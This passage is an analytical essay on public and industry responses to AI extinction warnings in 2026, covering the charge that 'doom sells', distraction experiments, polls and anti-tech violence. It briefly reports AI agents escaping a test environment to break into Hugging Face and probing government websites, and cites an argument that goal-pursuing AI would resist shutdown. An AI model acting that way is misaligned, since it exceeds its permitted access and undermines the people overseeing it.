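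On 9 September Hinton, an older and more famous researcher, told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", and the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." The science writer Philip Ball recounts the exchange in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an essay for the magazine Prospect. He finds it odd that a junior researcher caused such a panic by repeating what the philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued in a book in 2014. Events over the summer probably explain part of the reaction. Singal's *Will AI Kill You?* describes how, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models, and OpenAI noticed only when Hugging Face got in touch. OpenAI's leaders had also sounded alarmed a few days before Coxon resigned, so he became the face of a story that was already in the news.

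The companies responded quickly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, and on 12 September he published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked for external evaluators inside the companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. ANI (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* that Altman agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, while Musk posted "Dario is right". President Trump responded that the only guardrail the United States needed was a strong and smart president, and China dismissed the American executives' concerns as "fearmongering".

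Later that month journalists saw Anthropic's draft prospectus, the document a company shows investors before it first sells shares to the public. Risks took up about 80 of its 261 pages and the description of the business took up 48, according to *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026). The version Anthropic published in October had 93 pages of risks. In November investors bought $81 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $1.5 trillion. By the end of the first day of trading it was worth $1.3 trillion, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). That day Coxon was outside Anthropic's headquarters, where protesters were demanding a ban on AI that builds its own successors.

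### How common extinction stories are

In ordinary months, the public conversation about AI covers many topics besides extinction. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, analysed 371,312 English-language newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024 and 1,391,195 posts by verified Twitter accounts up to April 2023. They used software to place words with similar uses close together in a mathematical space, then searched for directions in that space that marked out topics. From the newspapers, they used only the text within two sentences of a term such as "artificial intelligence" or "chatbot". They also asked 44 AI professionals about the topics in 57 interviews, some before ChatGPT's release and some after.

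Only two of the more than sixty topics listed in the paper concern existential risk by name. The others include chips, cancer, banking, self-driving cars, bias, the Hollywood writers' strike and robot vacuum cleaners. On Twitter, the words closest to existential risk were "take over", "destroy", "utopia", "singularity" and "wipe out", so people there do seem to discuss the paradise and the extinction described in the previous section together. In newspapers, the closest words included "doomsday" but also "autonomous weapons" and "campaign to stop", which suggests that journalists were mixing human extinction with the separate campaign against killer robots.

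The list is a selection, and some topics are much bigger than others, so two topics out of sixty doesn't measure a share of coverage. The interviews are consistent with that low count, though, because extinction isn't among the difficulties that AI professionals talked about most: keeping up with the field, explaining their work to others, deciding who was responsible for harm, and trading off goals. However, one of the three large debates that Anthis and colleagues identify is whether to slow AI down or speed it up.

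Two earlier studies cited by Anthis and colleagues are consistent with this. Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz tracked keywords and sentiment in thirty years of New York Times coverage of AI and found that fear of losing control of AI grew, as did hope for benefits such as better healthcare. Their study predates ChatGPT and is now mainly of historical interest. More recently, Gilardi and colleagues examined the volume and tone of AI news and proposed four narratives: existential risk, acceleration, immediate harm to society, and a balance of risks.

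Extinction seems to have been one theme among many, at least until mid-2024. Newspapers between 2018 and 2024 also published a good deal about smart speakers, for example. This matters for Ball's claim that the AI industry has "groomed" the public for years to respond with awe to warnings like Hubinger's. None of these studies covers September 2026, however.

### The charge that doom sells

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a technology's advertised powers and presents them as dangers. Suppose a company claims that its advertisements can make anyone buy anything, and a critic replies that it is controlling people's minds. Though hostile, the critic has endorsed the company's claim and may help its sales more than its own marketing does, because people are less likely to suspect a critic of promoting the company.

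Critics say that warnings of extinction help to sell AI. Richard Seymour titled his essay for the magazine Jacobin *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch*. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna write in *The AI Con*, "Scratch a Doomer and find a Booster", as quoted in Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying*. They accept that some signatories of public warnings are genuinely worried, but say that others call AI dangerous to advertise its power, either to attract investment, as they say of Musk and Altman, or to fund their own research centres.

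The astrophysicist and writer Adam Becker argues more broadly in The Atlantic that people who predict destruction by superintelligence serve the same interests as people who predict salvation by it, whether they mean to or not, because both groups tell the public that an almost all-powerful machine is coming. He includes Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that such a machine should never exist. Ball's version is about who gets to be an expert. He says Silicon Valley has sold the world a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. When such men announce that their work is terribly dangerous, they are also saying how clever it is. But Ball thinks they "now seem to believe this myth themselves", so he isn't accusing them of lying.

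Ball says the industry imposed the extinction story on the public, but for its history he cites the philosopher Bostrom, the physicist Stephen Hawking, and Yudkowsky and Soares, two researchers at a nonprofit. It would be more accurate to say that the industry took over a story outsiders had already told. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (Rehak, 2025) is more cautious about the related idea of general AI, a system that can do any kind of intellectual work. It suggests that people keep discussing this idea partly because companies have business reasons to and partly because it is common in science fiction. It also notes that the term "artificial intelligence" first appeared in a 1955 proposal written partly to raise research funds, so large claims about AI have accompanied requests for money from the start.

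The complaint about criti-hype applies only when the advertised power is absent or exaggerated. If an AI system can break into another company's servers, a critic who says so is reporting a fact. By the autumn of 2026, the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic had made it hard to treat dangerous AI as purely an advertising claim. But a system that can break into servers is still far from one that can kill everyone, and "criti-hype" fairly describes the claims of anyone who treats proof of the first ability as proof of the second.

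"Doom sells" can mean that warnings attract investment, that they lead to rules that protect the biggest companies, or that the people who give them don't believe them. Any of these could be true without the others, and the evidence for each is quite different.

### Whether warnings attract investment

Fear can help sell a product. In a Super Bowl commercial for Amazon's assistant Alexa+, the actor Chris Hemsworth worries that it will kill him, and the ad shows several ways it might. Amazon evidently judged that this would not put customers off. But the ad was a joke, and a researcher's serious estimate of a one-in-ten chance of extinction may affect buyers differently.

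Anthropic raised $81 billion in its share sale after warning of "existential risks to humanity," but this doesn't show that the warning attracted investors, who had more ordinary reasons to buy. The company's revenue grew twelvefold in 2025, to nearly $4.6 billion, and reached $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Growth that fast would attract money with or without a warning. SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, had listed at $1.7 trillion earlier in the year with a prospectus that gave about 38 of its 277 pages to risks, although much of SpaceX's business is rockets.

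Comments from investors and analysts about the warnings point mildly the other way. In the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), the analyst Trevor Noren argued that misbehaving models raised doubts about whether Anthropic could keep growing, and that small investors had good reason to question its path. The company had been seeking a valuation of $2 trillion in September and got $1.5 trillion. Its growth had also slowed by then, so the shortfall can't be blamed entirely on the warnings, but the figures provide no evidence that the warnings raised the price.

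The 93 pages on risk cover cyberattacks, lawsuits and other ordinary dangers as well as extinction. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, noted that companies commonly list a sprawling set of risks before they go public, and a company that has disclosed a danger is harder to sue for hiding it. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly. He thinks Anthropic played down the danger to sound "as much as possible like a normal company". If Anthropic were using fear of extinction as a sales pitch, we would expect it to stress the danger to prospective investors, the ideal audience, but it mostly didn't. This evidence isn't decisive, because lawyers tone down everything in such a document.

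A weaker version of the charge is more plausible. Anthropic markets its caution as well as its AI. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* noted the company's suggestion in its prospectus that it is best placed to deal with the risks. Anthropic also wrote of trustworthy AI that "the market will reward it". A reputation for taking danger seriously is worth more if customers think there is danger. The company therefore has a commercial reason to talk about risk in general, though perhaps not to have its head of alignment research announce that it has no plan for superintelligence.

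Warnings may also attract people to AI work, and this is the strongest part of Becker's argument. Coxon read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school, and it helped form his fear of rogue AI. He then spent three years making AI models more capable, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Anthropic began with researchers who left OpenAI because they were worried about safety. In both cases, a warning that AI would be enormously powerful seems to have helped persuade talented people to work on it. They need not have been cynical, and money was probably not the main attraction.

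### Whether warnings protect the biggest companies

Economists call it "regulatory capture" when rules end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain. Andreessen's "bootleggers", who profit from a ban, are an older version of the idea. VandeHei and Allen cite critics who say Anthropic and OpenAI want regulation because it would benefit them as the dominant firms.

A fixed compliance cost burdens small companies more than large ones. Suppose a law requires every developer to spend $30 million a year on testing and audits. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came to about $33 billion at an annual rate, so the cost would be roughly 0.1% of its sales. A rival with sales of $60 million would lose half of them and might close. A legislator could avoid much of the problem by applying the rule only to very large models, so a company's attitude to exemptions for small developers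 is a useful clue to what it wants.

An agreement to slow down raises a similar suspicion, because if all the leading companies slow down together, whoever is ahead stays ahead. Thezvi interprets the published prospectus to mean that Anthropic will accept the embedded evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. Anthropic's defenders can reply that stopping alone would achieve little if competitors carried on. That is a fair point, but a company that wanted to keep its position would say the same. Anthropic's record on outside testing is also mixed. Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?* reported that, shortly before Coxon resigned, the company disclosed that it had not given its latest model to security organisations outside the United States, including the UK's AI Security Institute, which had tested OpenAI's newest model before release.

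The charge that warnings of extinction protect incumbents is much weaker against Coxon and MIRI. Coxon has suggested a temporary ban on making models more capable, and he says Anthropic should refuse to pursue recursive self-improvement. According to thezvi, recursive self-improvement is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company claims that it will lose to its rivals without it. MIRI wants the whole industry to halt. These proposals would hurt the largest companies most, so it is hard to say they protect incumbents, though a milder law inspired by the same alarm could still do so.

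A rule can help big companies and still be a good rule. Large manufacturers can afford drug trials far more easily than small ones can, yet few people conclude that drugs should go untested. The charge of regulatory capture is a good reason to read the details of a proposed law, ask who helped draft it, and prefer thresholds that spare small developers, but it is not evidence about whether the danger exists.

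### Whether the speakers believe it

The accusation of insincerity is the most serious of the three and has the least support. People were warning about superintelligence before there was any AI company to advertise. MIRI and Bostrom's book both predate Anthropic, which was founded in 2021. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. People outside AI companies still have interests, since nonprofits need donations, authors want readers, and Bender and Hanna are right that alarm can bring in research money. But someone who only wanted money from AI would have had easier ways to get it than asking governments to shut the industry down.

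Coxon's finances are often part of this argument. Anthropic's employees own none of their shares until they have worked there for six months, and he left after four. As he told Mills, he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, but he kept his shares in OpenAI. At Stanford in November, a professor asked whether this damaged his credibility, and NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* takes its title from his reply. He agreed that the shares were "blood money". A few days later, after people mocked him online, he promised to give the full value of the shares to AI safety organisations.

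The sacrifice at Anthropic is better evidence than the promise, because he made the sacrifice before he was famous, when nobody was pressing him. His OpenAI shares are harder to interpret than his critics suggest. He stood to profit if warnings of extinction raise the value of AI companies, but to lose savings if they frighten investors or bring restrictions. His friends did not see him as someone likely to quit on principle, and a former colleague called him a "normal researcher". One friend had argued that pretraining was dangerous but failed to persuade him to move away from it. This history suggests that he slowly changed his mind, and it would be strange for a planted spokesman.

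He also said that executives and senior researchers sound sensible in the press and express fear in private, which is the opposite of a marketing campaign. Marks's remark about senior staff supports him, and VandeHei and Allen say that dozens of people inside the companies had sounded increasingly frightened to them over several months. All of this is testimony, much of it anonymous, but if the fear were faked, these people would have to keep up the same pretence at work, in private and with reporters.

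The companies' actions are better evidence than anyone's statements, and that evidence is mixed. Axios (2026), in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, reported in August that OpenAI had paused some training of its newest models for two weeks. OpenAI paused training again in late September, according to the Associated Press (2026) in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, and then held back a new model that had done badly in safety evaluations. Altman also signalled that OpenAI would delay its share sale because of mounting safety risks. Such delays are expensive, and a company that saw danger only as publicity would have no reason to accept them.

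The pauses show that OpenAI took the misbehaviour of its present models seriously, which is a smaller claim than Hubinger's. They don't prove that the company feared extinction. Its agents had broken into another company's systems and probed government websites, and any firm in that position would have to worry about lawsuits, regulators and customers. A board that thought superintelligence was impossible might have ordered the same pauses.

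The companies have kept developing AI despite their warnings. Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days after Amodei's essay on slowing down. Wang and Soni report that the company gave safety work only about 6% of its research computing in one week that it sampled in July. By thezvi's count, it has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. Many people see this as hypocrisy, reasoning that nobody would keep building a product they expected to have a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone.

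Coxon says people at Anthropic understand the stakes but don't trust any competitor to be careful, so they feel obliged to build the technology first despite the danger. This belief is sincere, but it also suits the company extremely well. It lets employees keep their jobs, their shares and their sense of being on the right side, and each rival can say the same about the others. Coxon told Mills that fear of OpenAI and of China could become excessive and help to justify going faster. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but he expected that it eventually would under pressure. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* notes that Anthropic says it is taking steps to put safety first when safety and speed conflict. Continued building is good evidence against that promise, or at least that the company finds it hard to keep. It is much weaker evidence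 that the fear is fake, because people often do dangerous things when they sincerely think someone worse will do them otherwise.

### Motive and truth

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas distinguished between the truth of a statement and the truthfulness of the person who makes it. Someone can sincerely say something false or say something true for a bad reason. A speaker's motive is evidence about their truthfulness, but it helps listeners judge whether a claim is true only when they have to rely on the speaker's word.

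Listeners sometimes have to rely on insiders' testimony. VandeHei and Allen admit that the insiders' warnings are vague and "impossible to validate or appraise", but think it would be reckless to ignore people who have seen unreleased models. The weight such testimony deserves depends partly on the insider's interests. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 5% chance that the danger is real. An honest insider might warn nine times in ten if it is real and three times in ten if it isn't. A warning is then three times as likely if the danger is real, so it should raise the listener's estimate to about 14%. An insider who profits from alarm might warn nine times in ten in either case, so that warning provides no information about the danger and the estimate should stay at 5%.

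If a listener put the chance of extinction at 5% before hearing a warning, learning that the speaker profits from it should not push that estimate below 5%. The speaker's interest is a reason to disregard the warning, but it is not evidence that extinction is less likely, so it is a mistake to conclude that there is no danger because warnings of it sell. Beliefs the listener holds for other reasons, such as published test results or an argument they can follow for themselves, are unaffected. For example, MIRI argues that a system pursuing a long-term goal would resist being switched off, and whether that argument is sound would not change if an AI company's advertising department had written it.

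The computer scientist Cal Newport makes a similar argument that doesn't depend on money. Singal describes a New York Times column in which Newport says that alarmed AI leaders may not have seen anything the public hasn't, because many of them belong to the rationalist community that Yudkowsky founded, whose members always talk about AI this way. Singal, who discloses that he donates to effective altruist causes and knows some of the people involved, calls this "the Weirdo Argument" and dismisses it. He is right that odd habits don't make anyone wrong. But Newport has a point about evidence. If people would have been alarmed whatever they saw in the laboratory, their alarm is weak evidence of what is happening there. Coxon moved in rationalist circles in London before he worked in AI. The objection is weaker against people outside that culture, and it doesn't apply to arguments that readers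 can check.

The same reasoning applies to people who call the warnings panic. Newport contrasted the rationalists with cooler heads such as the Chinese government and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI models. Huang said he admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. Singal replies that Huang has more reason than anyone to oppose a panic. A slowdown would reduce orders for chips, so he would probably sound calm whether or not AI was safe. Andreessen's firm and Thiel both invest in AI companies, and the Chinese government may well prefer not to be bound by limits that American executives propose. Some of these critics could be right, just as Hubinger could. But anyone who discounts Amodei's warning because Anthropic had shares to sell should discount Huang's reassurance at least as much, since Nvidia's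 gain from calm is clearer than any gain Anthropic has made from fear.

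## What apocalyptic messages do to the people who hear them

A warning can affect its audience in ways unrelated to the speaker's motives. Critics say stories of AI doom distract people from present harms, make them give up, spread needless fear, or drive a few to violence. Researchers have tested the distraction claim in large experiments, but the evidence for the violence claim is limited to a handful of cases.

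### Distraction from present harms

In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, an essay for The Intercept, Lennard (2026) doesn't think it matters whether the executives who called for a slowdown in September believed what they said. Either way, she writes, warnings of extinction give them "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms" of AI, including those from data centres and military AI. She also finds the timing suspicious, because the warnings came just as people of different political views were uniting against data centres and AI in classrooms.

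In 2023 an editorial in Nature told people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, also cites critics in the Washington Post who said that people worried about extinction obsess over one kind of catastrophe to the exclusion of many others.

If attention works like this, someone who has just read about extinction should care less about biased software or lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested that prediction in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part twice. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

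Each experiment had four groups. The first read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to human existence. The second read about AI's immediate harms, the third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

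The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines on the average ratings. An asterisk marks an effect that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests.

| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
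| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people slightly more worried about extinction, although on a ten-point version of the capability question in the third study, the effect did not remain significant after correction for multiple tests. Only one number in the table supports the claim about distraction, the drop of 0.42 in the second study, and it narrowly missed significance after the correction. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so even if the headlines had no effect, three or four tests would have looked significant by chance at the usual threshold without a correction. When they repeated the impact question in the third study, the drop disappeared. The published figures for that study imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a real drop of more than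 about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely.

In every group of the third study, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. But they rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising if existential harm means human extinction. Perhaps most people gave a high rating to anything that sounded bad, which would make the impact scale poor at detecting any change, including distraction.

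The experiments also provide little evidence about the effects of apocalyptic framing as such. The headlines were about extinction but were written in the style of a sober newspaper. Participants read five of them once, whereas the public in September 2026 heard about the subject almost constantly for a week or more.

A bigger difficulty is that participants rated each harm separately, so they could give two harms high scores without choosing between them. Hoes and Gilardi also collected rankings, which do force a choice, but their published results concentrate on the ratings. Institutions have to choose, because a parliamentary committee can't spend the same morning on both superintelligence and wrongful arrests, and a foundation can't give the same grant twice. Lennard's complaint is mostly about what executives and governments get away with not doing, so a reader's unchanged concern about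 bias doesn't refute it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, likewise counts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulation.

Direct evidence on institutions is thin and mixed. Extinction came up in the White House and 10 Downing Street in late 2023, but that doesn't show that it displaced other issues. The House of Lords sided with the critics. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition and hermeneutical injustice?*, it called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, though its committee would not rule out catastrophe. In the newspapers that Anthis and colleagues studied, extinction was only one of many themes.

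In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence while local campaigns against data centres continued. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* describes fear of extinction and resistance to data centres as "two distinct channels of opposition". If so, one need not weaken the other. A proper test would count hearings, bills and grants on present harms before and after a surge of extinction warnings, and compare the change with that in a field without such a surge. Until someone does that, Lennard's claim about institutions is untested, though it is still in a better position than the claim about individuals.

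### Alarm, action and fatalism

People who expect the world to end might try to prevent it or might see no point in trying. In *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*, the psychologists Matthew Billet, Cindel White, Azim Shariff and Ara Norenzayan studied which people respond in each way. After six pilot studies with 2,079 people, they surveyed 1,409 Americans who were Catholic, mainline Protestant, evangelical Protestant, Jewish, Muslim or not religious. Nearly a third expected the world to end in their lifetime.

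The questionnaire measured five beliefs: how near the end is, whether humans will cause it, whether God or another supernatural force will, how much influence the respondent has over it, and whether it will be good or bad. Each person then read about one type of global risk. Respondents said how severe the risk was, how much of its damage they could tolerate, and whether they would support extreme measures against it, such as martial law or spending a huge part of the national budget (Petrova, 2026, *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*).

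In UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?*, people who thought the end was near saw the risk as more severe and were more willing to support extreme measures. People who believed humans would cause the end also saw greater risk. Those who expected God to cause it were less willing to support prevention. People who felt some personal control over the outcome were more willing to accept dramatic government action. These patterns held when the researchers accounted for neuroticism, conservatism, religious fundamentalism and a tendency to believe conspiracy theories.

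Warnings about AI usually describe a danger that is near and that humans are creating, so on this evidence they should encourage action more than resignation. Torres (2017) does cite a survey in which 11% of Americans said there was no need to worry about climate change because the apocalypse was imminent. But that fatalism rests on a belief about God's plans, and few warnings about AI appeal to such beliefs. Billet has said that dread of a climate apocalypse reduces young people's motivation. That may be true, but it is hard to reconcile with his finding that people who think the end is near are readier to act.

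People who thought the end of the world would be good could tolerate more risk, yet they also gave more support to extreme measures to prevent it, which puzzled the researchers. Billet told DW that people who believe they have a part to play, and expect a utopia afterwards, can bear threats that distress others. That might explain their tolerance for risk, but not their support for prevention.

The survey provides limited evidence about AI. The researchers divided respondents among five types of risk, so only about 280 people would have read about technological ones. A survey also can't show whether believing the end is near makes people want drastic measures, or whether people who like drastic measures are drawn to the belief.

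People do not always act on what they tell a pollster. *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024), a post on Oxford's Uehiro blog, cites an international Ipsos poll from May 2012 in which 8% of respondents said the apocalypse would come that December, when a cycle of the Mayan calendar ended. Few of them seem to have lost sleep or taken out large loans they didn't expect to repay.

Experiments avoid the problem of which came first, the message or the belief. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) tried to raise the priority people give to preventing extinction from any cause, including AI. They first asked what people already thought. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and the median Chinese respondent put it at 15%. The Americans showed little sign of fatalism, as 92% believed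 that humanity could reduce the risk. They thought governments had the most influence and ordinary citizens the least.

The American participants said extinction would need to be far more likely, about 30% at the median, before preventing it became society's very highest priority. In an experiment with 1,000 people, the researchers first asked some participants how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be before preventing it deserved that priority. Thinking about the smaller disaster made extinction look worse, and lowered its median threshold from 20% to 9.5%. But when participants divided limited resources between preventing extinction and causes such as healthcare and education, those who had first considered the city answered almost identically to those who had not.

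In another experiment, with 568 people, the researchers taught some of them to multiply the chance of an event by the size of its consequences, so that an unlikely disaster could still deserve attention. The training didn't change their priorities either, but it lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction to 5%, compared with 12% among people who had no training. These were exercises in reasoning, and a frightening film might have more effect. Still, together with the small effects that Hoes and Gilardi found, these results suggest that it is easier to change what people say about a danger than what they would give up to prevent it.

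### What polls on extinction measure

In polls taken in 2026, the share of Americans who take extinction by AI seriously ranged from 27% to 73%. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reported the low figure, based on 3,008 registered voters, and the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported the high one. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reported a figure in between, from a Politico poll of 2,064 adults. A 2023 YouGov poll had a much larger sample of 20,810 adults.

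| Poll | When | What it asked about | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026 | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Politico, in The Blaze | 13–15 September 2026 | How great the risk is that AI destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026 | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
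| YouGov | 2023 | Concern about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 19% very concerned, 27% somewhat |

Someone who thinks there is a 3% chance of extinction could honestly answer "unlikely" to The Argument and "very concerned" to Quinnipiac. Quinnipiac's phrase "could potentially threaten" is especially easy to agree with, because something can threaten human survival without ending it. But the wording can't explain the whole gap, since the September warnings came between the two polls.

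Comparing answers to one question over time avoids this problem. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives hardly changed, from 45% to 44%. Conservatives presumably heard about the same resignations and break-ins, so the warnings can't have had the same effect on everyone who heard them. The warnings also can't have caused all of the increase, because YouGov (2025) had already found concern rising the year before.

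The answer choices in a poll affect the result as much as the question does. Politico asked whether to pause AI development or carry on, and 48% chose a pause. Quinnipiac also offered slowing down, which 47% chose, while 30% wanted companies to stop until someone could evaluate the systems' safety. A campaigner could therefore truthfully put support for a pause at about half the country or at less than a third.

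Some poll answers are hard to reconcile. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, compared with 46% who were worried about AI in particular in 2023. AI is a technology, so the broader question ought to get the higher figure, unless opinion had shifted in between. Naming AI probably brings a particular story to mind. In October 2025, 61% of Americans told YouGov that AI was likely never to surpass human intelligence, according to Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (2025). If the headline is right, at least one person in ten must have thought it likely both that AI would destroy humanity and that it would never surpass human intelligence. This suggests that many respondents hadn't thought the matter through, although the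 two answers don't strictly contradict each other, because a machine less intelligent than people could still launch missiles.

Fear of extinction also looks smaller next to other worries. Only 6% of the voters polled by The Argument put AI among their two most important issues. The Argument's headline goes too far in concluding from this that a quarter of voters expect possible extinction and "don't care", since people can care about something without putting it at the top of a list. Coleman and colleagues found that 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority when they considered it alone, but another sample ranked it sixth out of eight issues, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The rankings varied unusually widely, so many participants must have placed extinction near the top and many others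 near the bottom.

People also worry more about other people than about machines. Quinnipiac found that 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about autonomous AI agents. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that AI entered the top ten fears in Chapman University's survey for the first time, but as a danger to politics and the economy. Corrupt officials came first, as they do every year. Chapman collected its answers in the spring, before the September warnings, so its survey can't measure their effect.

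These polls cannot show that the public is in a moral panic, because that depends on whether the alarm exceeds the danger, and polls measure only the alarm. The evidence of any panic before September is weak, because the public did not rank AI above healthcare, as a panicked public surely would have.

### Violence against people who build AI

In *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (2026), Jordyn Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University, sees the danger as coming from a few listeners rather than the average one. She argues that people who think the end is close tolerate more risk and become readier to support or commit extreme acts, since the ordinary rules no longer seem to apply. She compares this with the Islamic State, which used a vision of the last days to justify brutality and recruit followers, and with white supremacists who attack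 infrastructure to hasten society's collapse. She thinks AI executives have helped create a similar story about their own products.

Abrams's main case is an April 2026 attack in which, by her account, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco and then tried to break into OpenAI's headquarters. The suspect, Daniel Moreno-Gama, had earlier told reporters making a podcast that AI "would likely lead to the end of the human race". She says he also had a manifesto that predicted humanity's destruction and listed AI leaders to kill.

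The suspect's podcast interview is better evidence than most suspects' statements because he gave it before the attack and so wasn't inventing an excuse. It shows what he believed and, with the manifesto, how he justified violence. It doesn't show that the belief caused the attack, or that he got the belief from executives. He might have got it from a book or an online forum, and something else in his life might explain why he acted when others with the same belief did not.

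Abrams's other cases are weaker support. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, wanted to destroy industrial society, and he began sending bombs in 1978, decades before any AI company warned about extinction. The Zizians are a cult-like group that Abrams links to six deaths. Their leader, Ziz LaSota, came to see AI as a threat and, according to Abrams, accepted violence to stop it. But Abrams doesn't explain how any of the six deaths was supposed to hinder AI, so apocalyptic beliefs may not have motivated the killings. She also notes that LaSota was not representative of the rationalist community.

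The survey by Billet and colleagues supports part of Abrams's argument, since people who thought the end was near did favour extreme measures. However, these were government measures, such as martial law. Wanting the state to act drastically is very different from throwing a firebomb, and it might even make private violence seem less necessary. Abrams also cites a poll in which nearly 40% of Americans said they were living in the end times. The Pew Research Center points out that such beliefs often draw on scripture, and in Billet's survey, people who expected God to end the world were less willing to support extreme measures.

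Millions of people who believe AI may destroy humanity never hurt anyone. In Politico's poll, 17% thought this outcome almost certain, which would be about 45 million people if the respondents are typical of American adults. The belief alone is nowhere near enough to make someone violent, but apocalyptic rhetoric could still lead to some violence. If a message pushed only one in ten million of those believers to violence, it would produce four or five attackers, too few for any survey to detect.

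Abrams accepts that AI leaders must be open about the risks, and wants them to present the facts without "doomerism". But some of her examples are already quite restrained. She quotes Altman telling senators that if AI goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong", which has none of the features of an apocalyptic framing. If a statement that mild can contribute to violence, a change of tone won't prevent it, because the claim itself frightens people. An experiment that kept the stated odds of extinction fixed and varied only the language would help separate the effect of the claim from the effect of the tone.

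The risk that a stranger will misuse a warning doesn't justify silence from someone who sincerely believes that a product may kill everyone. An engineer who finds a crack in a dam has to tell the town, even though an angry resident might attack the builder. Silence would also prevent peaceful responses such as laws, safety tests and resignations, which are far more common than firebombs. The person giving the warning is still responsible for describing the danger accurately and telling people what they can do about it.

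Speakers can avoid telling an audience that certain people are guilty of ending the world and that nothing lawful can stop them. This advice applies both to people who warn about AI and to their opponents. Andreessen called slowing AI down a form of murder, and Thiel named a climate campaigner and an AI researcher as examples of the Antichrist. Someone who took either of them literally would have a reason to attack the other side.

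## Why new technologies are blamed for old social problems

A moral panic is a surge of public alarm about a supposed threat to society that is out of proportion to the harm. The sociologist Stanley Cohen developed the idea in a 1972 book about the Mods and Rockers, two groups of British teenagers whose disturbances at seaside resorts in 1964 caused an outcry. Calling an alarm a moral panic has since become a standard way to dismiss it, including when the alarm is about technology. Cohen's idea helps explain how people come to blame a new technology for an old problem, but it is much less useful for deciding whether the technology deserves the blame.

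### Cohen's account and the five criteria

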